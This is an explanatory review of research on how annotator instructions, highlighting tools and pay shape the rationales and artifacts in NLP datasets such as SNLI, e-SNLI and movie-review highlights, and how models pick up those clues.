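# How annotator incentives and instructions shape the rationales used to supervise models

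## What annotator rationales are and what people can report

Annotator rationales are the reasons people give when they label data for machine learning. For example, an annotator who labels a film review negative might mark the words that show it or write a sentence explaining the choice. Researchers collect anywhere from a few dozen to more than half a million rationales at a time, many of them from crowdworkers, who do short paid jobs through online platforms. They use the rationales to train language models and to score the explanations that models produce. Other people set the annotators' instructions, software and pay, all of which can affect what annotators write.

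### One sentence pair, explained three ways

In natural language inference, a person or a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and the hypothesis "A white race dog runs around his yard" are labeled a contradiction.

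A highlight marks words in the input, here most naturally "track" and "yard". A free-text explanation is a sentence the annotator writes. For this item, e-SNLI, a large collection of explained sentence pairs, has "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A structured explanation follows a fixed form. In the scheme from *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023), the annotator links a phrase in one sentence to a phrase in the other and labels the relation as synonym, antonym or hypernym (a broader term). Here, the annotator would probably link "on the track" to "around his yard" as antonyms, in the scheme's loose sense of phrases that conflict.

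The contradiction depends on a fact that neither sentence contains, and only the free-text version states it. The highlight marks two words, but the reader has to work out how they conflict. The antonym link identifies the relation between them without giving a reason for it. Free text is hard to check, however, because it can take any form. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations and sorts them into these three types. It reports complaints about quality control from the people who built each of two popular free-text collections.

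The requester, the person or organisation that commissions rationales, writes the instructions, builds or picks the tool, sets the pay and the grounds for rejecting work, and filters the results. These choices can determine much of what a rationale contains before an annotator starts work. Ray Choudhury and colleagues hired three professional annotators, trained them on 200 items from each of two source datasets, and showed them the gold label (the answer the dataset treats as correct) with every item. Contradictions had to contain at least one antonym link, and items with other labels could not contain any. In an entailment, links had to cover every word of the second sentence. The requesters sent back items that broke the rules. The rules included no way for annotators to record doubts about a label.

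Pay affects annotators' work less visibly. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve questions for requesters to ask about their task designs, with a running example in which workers judge whether products match the search "paella pan". A bonus for every match gives workers a motive to find too many. Workers who suspect that the requester will withhold payment may skip the task or quit early, which changes who is left doing it. Some will do the minimum needed to have their work accepted. The order of items can also matter, since workers who have just seen several products unrelated to kitchens may be more likely to judge an ordinary saucepan a match. The checklist covers possible biases in labels and doesn't estimate how strong each one is. But a worker with a motive to rush a label presumably has a stronger one when they must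 also write a reason for it.

### What the rationales are for

Wiegreffe and Marasović found three uses for human rationales. Developers use them as extra training signal, so that a model learning to classify reviews is given the words the annotator marked as well as the label "negative". Developers also use them as examples when training models to produce explanations along with their answers. Evaluators use them to score a model's explanation by how closely it matches what people marked. For this last purpose, the benchmark *ERASER* (2019) put datasets for sentiment, inference and question answering into one format, all with human-marked rationales. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, objects that using such a leaderboard means assuming that people can give valid explanations, and that all of those explanations can serve equally as ground truth.

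Highlights can lack *sufficiency* or *comprehensiveness*, and either flaw can be harmless in one use but serious in another. Wiegreffe and Marasović discuss a negative review whose author calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and declines to "waste any more words on it". A highlight on "extraordinarily horrendous" is sufficient because those words support the label when read alone. It is not comprehensive, because a reader could still infer the label from the refusal to waste words if those two words were removed. Marking both passages would make the highlight comprehensive. For some labels, such as "no personal attack", no highlight can be sufficient because the comment contains nothing to mark.

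Researchers run the same two tests on models, by deleting text and watching the model's confidence. In the version Ray Choudhury and colleagues used, with p for the probability the model gives to the label it originally predicted:

- comprehensiveness score = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlight)
- sufficiency score = p(whole text) − p(highlight alone)

Suppose a model is 95% confident that the review is negative, 55% confident without the highlighted words and 90% confident with only those words. The scores are the drops in confidence, 0.40 and 0.05. A good highlight should produce a large drop when its words are deleted and a small one when only they are kept. Ray Choudhury and colleagues repeated the measurement with increasing numbers of phrases and found that six fine-tuned models relied on the links people had marked, most of all where the annotators agreed with one another.

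*Plausibility* is how convincing a model's explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what produced the decision. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model might call a review negative whenever a certain director's name appears, but highlight "horrendous" as its explanation. Readers would find the highlight convincing even though it is not the reason for the decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats plausibility and faithfulness as separate dimensions and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps a user do what they set out to do.

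Evaluators often measure plausibility as overlap with human highlights, so the annotator's instructions affect the model's score. If a review uses "great" three times and the annotator marks only one, a model that marks all three gets a precision of one third without making a mistake. The same partial highlight would do little harm as a training signal. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that fairly evaluating models built to give comprehensive highlights requires comprehensive human highlights, and observe that annotators are not typically instructed to provide them.

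The last of the standard measures is *inter-annotator agreement*, which is how often people give the same item the same annotation. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two annotators, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two people agree on 80 of 100 items and would have agreed on 50 by chance, their kappa is 0.6. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two trained students sorted explanations by type of reasoning, with a kappa of about 0.8 on both of the paper's datasets.

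High agreement figures need careful interpretation, though. For the shortest phrases in their sentence pairs, Ray Choudhury and colleagues report agreement of 0.86 on which relation holds (by Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators), but this covers only the 831 links that all three annotators marked identically. Another 4,046 links came from one annotator alone, and 3,073 still did when a single shared word at each end counted as a match. The researchers interpret these as complementary reasons. They are probably right about many of them, but the count doesn't show which links were complementary and which the other two annotators overlooked. The rules must also have raised the 0.86, since all the annotators saw the gold label and could mark antonyms under only one of the three labels.

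### What people can say about their own judgments

The obvious way to tell whether a rationale is distorted is to compare it with the annotator's real reason, but it is far from clear that annotators know that reason. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers raised it, nearly everybody denied that it had affected their choice.

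In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the rate of target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students answered that it was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Most found the solution, a pendulum, only after the experimenter had casually set one cord swinging, and fewer than a third credited this hint. Some participants had seen a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited that one.

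Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked what caused their response, they judge what would plausibly cause such a response and report that, rather than recalling what happened in their heads. The best evidence is that people who only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences, with much the same errors, as participants reported. Since people who never took part can give much the same reports, participants' reports need not draw on any private knowledge.

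The authors acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The hidden influence may have been one of several necessary causes, in which case a participant who named another cause was partly right. The stocking shoppers may simply have wanted to avoid looking silly. The authors also conceded that such studies don't prove that people could never report accurately, for instance if somebody stopped them in the middle of the process.

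In the main reply to Nisbett and Wilson, *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can report what they are attending to and what they can still remember of it afterwards, but that reports go wrong when the question concerns something they never attended to. They distinguish three levels of verbal report. At Level 1, people speak thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they put something non-verbal, such as an image, into words. At Level 3, they have to select, infer or explain, and being asked to do this starts to change their thinking. Ericsson and Simon say that many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions came too late or invited answers that didn't require memory.

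Reports made during a task are much better. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before placing each card, and their placement contradicted that rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that speaking during a decision gave more material, and more insight into the steps, than speaking afterward.

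The dispute matters less for annotation than one might expect, because both sides would be suspicious of what annotators do. A requester typically asks for reasons after the label has been chosen and wants them in a form that strangers can follow, which makes them Level 3 reports. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, concluded that thinking aloud does not change the course of thought but explaining it to someone else does, mostly for the better, because people adopt more orderly strategies that are easier to communicate. Asking for explanations may well improve the labels, then, while making the explanations a worse record of how people label when nobody asks. Few developers, however, would want a model to explain itself in the style of a think-aloud transcript, which for a multiplication contains fragments such as "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "let's see".

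### Reasons that hold whoever gives them

A rationale can also be judged by whether it justifies the label, even if it poorly reports the annotator's thinking. That race tracks are not usually in yards is a good reason for "contradiction" whether or not the annotator thought of it, and any reader can check it.

What makes a good rationale depends on the kind of explanation it gives, and Tan distinguishes three kinds. A *proximal mechanism* explains at least part of how the label follows from the text. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, it might say that "it" in the second sentence of the source refers to the album and that "on July 1, 1997" dates the release. *Evidence* only points to the two sentences. Tan thinks evidence by itself does not explain, so no highlight would count as an explanation. A *procedure* is a rule one can apply directly, for example that two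 people are married if the words "and his wife" stand between their names. A programmer could turn that rule into code, but would find it hard to do the same with the explanation about the album.

Tan doubts that annotators can reliably explain the mechanism behind a label, even when the label is right. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say why. Everyday explanations also routinely skip steps. In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes men in green hats who appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The annotator explained the entailment by writing that the men are attending the festival, and it is hard to say what else they could have written.

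The question "why?" is too open, so requesters ask annotators a narrower one, which Tan calls a proxy question, and the annotators answer that instead.

### Defending somebody else's label

Annotators often explain labels that they did not choose. For CoS-E, a set of explanations for commonsense questions, workers had to say why "the predicted output" was the most appropriate answer, according to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022). Workers on e-SNLI also explained labels that were already fixed. This assumes that the annotator believes the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović write that when the annotator does not, the explanation is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess".

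Annotators fairly often disagree with the label a dataset treats as correct. For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had annotators choose their own labels for 122 sentence pairs and then explain them, collecting 1,415 explanations. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of that stance. The labels were 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction. One annotator reasoned that "most pundits" could mean a very large following. Another pointed out that he might have two followers out of three. If the researchers had fixed entailment as the gold label and asked the second annotator to explain it, that person would have written a competent argument for something they did not think.

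An annotator who explains a label someone else chose is much like Nisbett and Wilson's bystander, working out what would make a given answer reasonable. The annotator may have no private process to misreport, since they never made the judgment. Their explanation can still be sound and useful for training, but it is very weak evidence of how people reach such labels. Requesters can reduce the problem by collecting the label and the reason from the same person or, as Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest, by at least asking whether the explainer agrees with the label.

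Some rationales now come from language models instead of human annotators. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) describes training data for which a language model received both sentences and the gold label and marked the supporting words. The stated advantage is that a model can produce rationales once it has the answer, even if it is not among the best at the task. Presumably people who are not especially good at the task can also produce rationales when they are given the answer.

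### Error, low effort and a different question

A rationale that doesn't match the answer key may contain an error. Jiang and colleagues found six responses, on three items, whose explanations showed that the annotator had misread the sentences. They could tell because the annotators were explaining labels they had chosen themselves. When someone else chooses the label, a misreading can look much like a strained attempt to defend it.

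Low effort is harder to identify from the text. The sentence about the men at the festival might come from a worker hurrying to the next item, or from a careful one with nothing to add. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as the same wording under unrelated items, or a change in what workers write when their pay changes. These shortcuts can leave annotation artifacts, which are regularities that a model learns instead of the intended skill.

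Rationales can also differ because annotators followed different instructions. A conscientious person asked to mark the most important words in the "horrendous" review marks two. If asked to mark every word that reflects the sentiment, the same person also marks the reviewer's refusal to waste more words. An overlap score counts the difference as disagreement, though both rationales are correct for the instructions given.

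People also differ under identical instructions. Hong and colleagues compared crowdworkers who had explained many of the same items, and found that one relied on inference from background knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. A requester who filters for consistency will discard some of this variation along with careless work. Jiang and colleagues found that the usual filter of dropping people who miss control items with known answers did not work on their data, because even on the 12 pairs where all five earlier annotators had agreed, people chose other labels and gave legitimate reasons.

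## Sentence-pair datasets: how workers' shortcuts became clues for models

Workers who write sentences for an inference dataset do much the same job as annotators who explain somebody else's label, because both are given a label and must write something that fits it. Workers wrote the sentences in SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, this way, and e-SNLI's workers later explained them. Researchers have examined each step between the instructions workers read and the clues models pick up, though mostly on different datasets.

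### Three sentences for every caption

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected the SNLI dataset on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork platform, and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (definitely true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (might be true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (definitely false). The original caption became the premise, and each new caption became a hypothesis, labeled by the kind of caption the worker had been asked to write. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs.

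The requesters enforced little, setting no minimum length and accepting fragments. After a few workers reused one sentence under many captions, the requesters forbade this on a page of frequently asked questions. Four more workers then labeled each of about 57,000 pairs, and at least three of the five labels matched in 98% of these pairs.

Workers can fill each box quickly. One SNLI caption reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The true sentence, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", drops detail. The possible one adds a motive, that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", which the caption neither supports nor rules out. The false one, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", uses negation. All three fit their labels, and the same techniques work for almost any caption.

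### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested whether such habits revealed the labels. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and adjacent word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, a classifier given only one of them should do little better than guessing. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset made the same way from more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten datasets.

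To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues scored each word by its pointwise mutual information with each label:

- PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

A word equally common under every label scores 0. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions and a word appears only in those, the ratio inside the logarithm is 3. The researchers added 100 to every count to keep rare words from topping the list.

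General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" indicated entailment. Modifiers such as "tall" and "sad", and superlatives such as "favorite", indicated a neutral hypothesis. Contradictions had "nobody" and "no", as well as "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. Length and word overlap were also clues. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (roughly, words) were neutral, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

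Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items by whether fastText had classified them correctly, and tested three stronger models that read both sentences. The best of them scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but items with obvious clues may also be easier for a model that compares the sentences. The score on the hard items is also about twice the guessing rate.

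SNLI's validators could hardly have caught the problem, because they judged one pair at a time and the individual pairs were mostly fine. Deleting the easy items isn't a simple fix. If a requester removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a clue that the label is something else. Deletion also discards examples that teach models valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that keeps such items but gives them less weight in training.

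### From the instructions to the workers' habits

Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the instructions suggest a strategy, that workers adopt it because it is quick, and that models learn the resulting patterns in the workers' sentences. Their tests gave evidence of these patterns and weaker evidence that models used them. The only evidence they had that the instructions influenced workers was a resemblance between the dogs example and the data. The example contains "animals" and "outdoors", drops the number of dogs and adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"), all of which recur in the data. They thought it had "likely primed" the workers, but had no comparison group that saw a different example.

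Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied this first link in 14 other datasets, mostly for question answering. They found the most common phrase pattern in each requester's examples and searched for it in the workers' output. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and 61% of the collected items. In MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, all three examples for event duration contained "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions.

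But "how long" is also the natural way to ask about duration. To separate the effect of the examples from that of the task, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students in language processing write questions with and without examples. The share of "how long" questions was 68% with examples and 38% without. In a second task, about working out what a phrase refers to, the share of "what is the name" questions was 32% with examples and 8% without. The task explains a good part of the "how long" pattern, and the examples seem to explain much of the rest. Ten graduate students are a small and unusual sample, but this comparison is better evidence than a resemblance between instructions and data.

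Parmar and colleagues also tested how the pattern affected models. Smaller models trained only on items with the pattern averaged an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 55.9 on new items with it and 42.2 on items without it. Training on the full data cut the gap to 4 points for smaller models and 1.4 for larger ones.

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) study how workers' strategies lead to regularities in the data. They had 73 crowdworkers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages. They logged time and keystrokes, how much text each worker copied from the passage, how often a worker's questions resembled one another, and whether the worker typed the correct answer first. Workers who showed more signs of taking shortcuts tended to do worse on tests in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Their questions were also easier for models that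 had seen only part of the input, such as the answer options without the question.

A model trained on questions from the third of workers who took the most shortcuts, by a combined measure, scored 83.4% on everyone else's questions, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on questions from randomly chosen workers. Working time and effort correlated weakly with how easily the partial-input models solved a worker's questions, while copying and typing the answer first correlated more strongly. Malaviya and colleagues observed these habits but didn't change anything to make workers take more or fewer shortcuts. Neither passage length nor the number of questions a worker had already written predicted who would take them.

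Pay may encourage the same habits, even when it rewards quality. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) describes an inference data collection that paid workers a base rate of $1 per task. Those who did more than 25 tasks in a round got another $5 if other workers' labels confirmed at least 95% of their sentences. They risked losing the job if that share fell below 70%. A worker who wants the bonus has a reason to write "nobody is outside" instead of a subtle contradiction that another worker might label neutral. None of the studies discussed here compared artifacts under different pay, so this is a guess.

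### Habits that identify the writer

Some patterns in a dataset come from a single worker. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets that recorded who wrote each item: MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. Giving BERT, then a strong language model, the identity of each item's writer raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points. BERT could also recognise prolific writers from their text alone, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five in CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 in MultiNLI.

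Geva and colleagues then tested the model on groups of five writers whose work it had never seen, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, it was lower for some groups and higher for others, and the largest drops were about 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MultiNLI.

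A new writer's items might simply be harder. The researchers held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's items into the training data, which should help little if difficulty is the problem. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on the two question sets and hardly changed on MultiNLI, so personal quirks seem to matter much less in the inference data. MultiNLI could still contain artifacts, because a shortcut that many workers share, such as negation, also helps a model with an unseen writer's sentences, and separating the writers won't reveal it.

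### Editing a draft instead of writing from scratch

If workers write "never" because they start from an empty box, giving them a different starting point should change the data. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tested this in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, using 19 professional annotators to collect 8,500 examples under each of five designs. In the baseline, annotators wrote into empty boxes. In two other designs, they edited existing text to fit each label, starting from a copy of the premise in one and a similar sentence from Wikipedia in the other. A fourth design kept the empty boxes but used whole paragraphs as premises.

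The table gives the accuracy of a classifier that saw only the hypothesis, followed by the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight other language tasks. To get the SuperGLUE score, the researchers trained the model RoBERTa on the new data and then on each task.

| Design | Hypothesis-only accuracy | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Write from scratch | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Write about a whole paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 |
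| Edit a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |

Editing a copy of the premise removed most of the artifacts that this test can detect. In the baseline data, 231 of 255 hypotheses with "never" were contradictions, and no comparably strong clue appeared in the edited data. Editors probably still made the easiest change they could, but those changes left fewer clues in the hypothesis. One editor, for example, turned a sentence about a standpoint that promotes Deaf people's rights into a contradiction by changing "promote" to "demote", an edit that is much less obvious without the premise.

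Training on the edited data helped models on other tasks less than training on the baseline data, though it was still better than no inference training, which gave 67.3. A second model showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. The fifth design, which made annotators contrast two premises, also transferred worse than the baseline and produced only two of the three labels. Editing saved no time, since every design took three to four minutes per prompt. Bowman and colleagues conclude that artifacts are a tolerable side effect of free writing when the data is for training, and that the new designs may suit test data better.

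### Whether current models use the clues

The models in these studies are now history. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight newer ones, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by deleting words that a person would need. They measured how much of each model's advantage over chance survived:

- retention = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

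With three labels, a model that drops from 90% to 67% retains about 59% of its above-chance accuracy. When the researchers deleted all nouns, the seven models that answered directly retained 36–70% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. For ANLI, workers had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model, and *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that models shown only the hypothesis do poorly on it. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, retained 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

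The models might have memorised MultiNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new items from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026. Without nouns, all eight models retained more on items in MultiNLI's style (50–75%) than on items written to avoid its clues (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs, which leaves out "no" and "never", all seven models tested retained more on the items written to avoid the clues. The models scored 93–98% on intact versions of those items, so they evidently don't need the old clues, though they can use them when little else is left. Two language models wrote the new items and usually one volunteer checked each, so the comparison between styles is more reliable than the exact figures.

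Success on partial input doesn't always come from a shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models the answer options without the question, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 56% on grade-school science. Some of the written reasoning was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like a "messy" number, but more often the models tried to infer the missing question. When they did this on the science questions, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% if they answered wrongly.

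New datasets can avoid SNLI's problem. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two models that saw only the hypothesis had F1 scores of 21–29%, below the 33% expected from guessing. These low scores are encouraging, but a model that answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing could score that low on any dataset.

Language models that replace the workers can also leave artifacts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86–96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 produced the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. The models weren't paid per sentence, so a wish to save paid time can't explain the repetition. The instructions may explain some of it. The example Mistral received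 included the entailment "There are animals outdoors", and 99% of the hypotheses containing "There" in its data were entailments.

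## Movie reviews: how the highlighting tool changes the words people select

People who highlight a movie review select words the reviewer wrote, so they can't write stock sentences the way SNLI's caption workers did. The requester can still influence how many words they select and which ones.

### Training a classifier on highlights

A label such as "positive" doesn't identify which of a review's several hundred words are responsible for it, and a learning algorithm may need a great many labeled reviews to find them. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, tried to speed up learning by having annotators mark those words. They asked for the words and phrases that argued most strongly for watching the film or, in a negative review, for avoiding it. They also discouraged thoroughness, telling annotators that they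 could skim plot summaries and were "probably doing too much work" if they went back over a paragraph looking for more.

Annotators bolded their chosen words in an HTML editor. One of the paper's authors highlighted 1,800 reviews this way, averaging 8.55 highlights per review, always in support of the dataset's existing label.

The researchers then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that here gives every word in the vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. For each highlight they made a *contrast example*, a copy of the review with that highlight deleted. The copy of a positive review is usually still positive, but the classifier should be less sure of it. Training therefore had to satisfy, as far as possible:

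- score(review) − score(review without the highlight) ≥ μ

Here μ is a margin that the researchers tune, and for negative reviews the difference is reversed. One of the sample highlights they showed annotators is "the romance was enchanting". Suppose "the" and "was" also occur elsewhere in the review, while "romance" and "enchanting" do not. The classifier uses only whether a word occurs, so deleting the highlight changes the score by the combined weight of just two of several hundred candidate words, "romance" and "enchanting", and that combined weight must be at least μ.

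Adding highlights to 1,600 training reviews raised a classifier's accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%, and spreading a similar number of highlights across all the reviews worked about as well. The unhighlighted text was also useful, since a classifier trained only on that text did better than one trained only on the highlighted words.

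One of the paper's authors, not a typical annotator, made all of the training highlights. In *Modeling Annotators* (2008), Zaidan and Eisner modeled how each annotator chooses highlights and reported significant accuracy gains for every annotator, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one person's diligence. Diligence did vary, since two paid students with the same guidelines and tool averaged 5.0 and 10.1 highlights per review.

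### Six ways of asking

Zaidan and colleagues wanted a sample of the evidence, but Sen and colleagues, who collected highlights on reviews in 2020, told annotators to "Select ALL words and phrases" that suggest the label. Annotators who take "ALL" literally should mark far more. In *Explaining Why* (2022), Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues tested whether people mark more when given this kind of instruction.

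The participants were 332 people in the United States and Britain, recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific. Each received $10 for a session with a median length of 33 minutes, or about $18 an hour. The fee was the same however many words they marked, so highlighting more took extra time without raising their pay. Everyone read the same ten reviews in the same order, 2,254 words in all. Some reviews were strongly positive, some were strongly negative, and two mostly described the film instead of judging it. Participants chose a label on one screen and highlighted words on the next, where they had to mark at least one word before moving on.

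The experiment had three phases with new participants in each, and Sullivan and colleagues report results for 18 people per condition. In the first phase, everyone could either click on single words or drag across a passage, and only the instructions differed. The six versions were:

- a neutral request for the most important words and phrases that suggest the label
- the neutral request, limited to words that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews
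- the neutral request, with a target of 10% to 20% of the words
- the same target, with a counter on the screen showing the percentage so far
- the wording from Zaidan and colleagues
- the wording from Sen and colleagues

The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the version, and the differences were not statistically significant. People also marked much the same words. The number of participants, out of 18, who chose each word was closely correlated between different instructions (0.91 to 0.95). The instructions did have small local effects. In the remark "you'll be glad I didn't say too much", most of the people who had to think about other reviews marked "you'll be glad", although it isn't a comment on the film.

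This is limited evidence against an effect of wording. With 18 people per version and standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, the study could easily have missed a real difference of three points. The percentage target was also a weak test, because people without a target marked about 12% anyway. Wording did have an effect in a separate study (see "Same texts, different instructions").

The share of words people marked varied much more between individuals than between sets of instructions. Among people who read Zaidan and colleagues' wording, a quarter marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

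### Clicking instead of dragging

In the third phase, Sullivan and colleagues varied the highlighting tool. One group could still drag across a passage, while a second had to click each word separately. Both groups got Zaidan and colleagues' wording. A third group also had to click, but its instructions asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". In principle, having to click shouldn't affect the result, since people can still mark a five-word phrase with five clicks.

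The table shows the median share of words that people marked, followed by how many of the 18 people in each group marked each of two passages from a short negative review. The review opens by calling the film the "worst movie I have seen" and ends with a joke that one would watch it only if every other film on earth "had been destroyed".

| Tool and request | Share of words marked | Marked all of "worst movie I have seen" | Marked "destroyed" |
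|---|---|---|---|
| Drag or click, "words and phrases" | 14.2% | 9 | 6 |
| Click only, "words and phrases" | 5.7% | 3 | 12 |
| Click only, "words" | 4.5% | 1 | 11 |

All 54 people marked "worst", but most of those who could only click left out some or all of the phrase around it. In the click-only group that could choose phrases, five people marked only "worst movie" and ten marked only "worst". Most of the people asked for "words" also marked only "worst". In the same review, about half of the people who could drag marked "movie is so bad", while most of those who could only click marked "bad".

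In the joke about other films, some of the people who could drag marked most of the sentence, which makes sense as a reason. Most of the people who could only click marked its last word, "destroyed", which sounds negative on its own but here refers to every film except the one under review.

People who could only click also marked different kinds of words. Among people who could drag, 27% of the marked words were nouns and 17% were adjectives. Among people who had to click and were asked for "words", 37% were adjectives. This second group marked 22% of all the adjectives in the reviews, not so far below the 31% marked by people who could drag, but less than 7% of the words in each other part of speech. Some of this must be due to the task, since adjectives carry a lot of the opinion in a review.

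Sullivan and colleagues had thought that removing dragging might make people choose words more deliberately. People in the click-only groups may have done so, or they may simply have disliked clicking. They finished significantly faster, which fits either explanation.

Asking for "words" instead of "words and phrases" is itself a change of wording, and it raised one-word selections from 47% to 71% of the total and improved agreement between annotators. A fairer reading of the whole experiment is that naming a smaller unit changes selections more than rephrasing a request for important passages, which changes little. However, every group asked for "words" had to click, so it is unclear whether people who could drag would have followed that instruction.

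Sullivan and colleagues didn't train models on each group's highlights, so we can only infer how the highlights would affect a classifier. In the 2007 method, a highlight on "worst movie I have seen" requires the weights of those five words to add up to the margin (leaving out any that occur elsewhere in the review). If only "worst" is highlighted, its weight alone must reach the margin, which is probably harmless. But a highlight on "destroyed" pushes the classifier to treat that word as a sign of a bad film wherever it appears, including in praise for a disaster movie.

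How annotators highlight text also affects evaluation scores. A model that marks all five words of "worst movie I have seen" gets a precision of 100% if the annotator dragged across the phrase, but 20% if the annotator clicked only on "worst".

### Agreement on labels, disagreement on reasons

Participants hardly ever disagreed about whether a review was positive, but they agreed much less about which words to highlight. Sullivan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of annotators. For labels, alpha was a perfect 1.0 on six reviews in every condition and at least 0.8 on the other four. For highlights, it was about 0.3, with the lowest values mostly on long reviews and on those with more description than judgment. The highest average for any condition was 0.38, for people who clicked on "words". The average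 was 0.29 for people who had the same instructions but were asked for "words and phrases".

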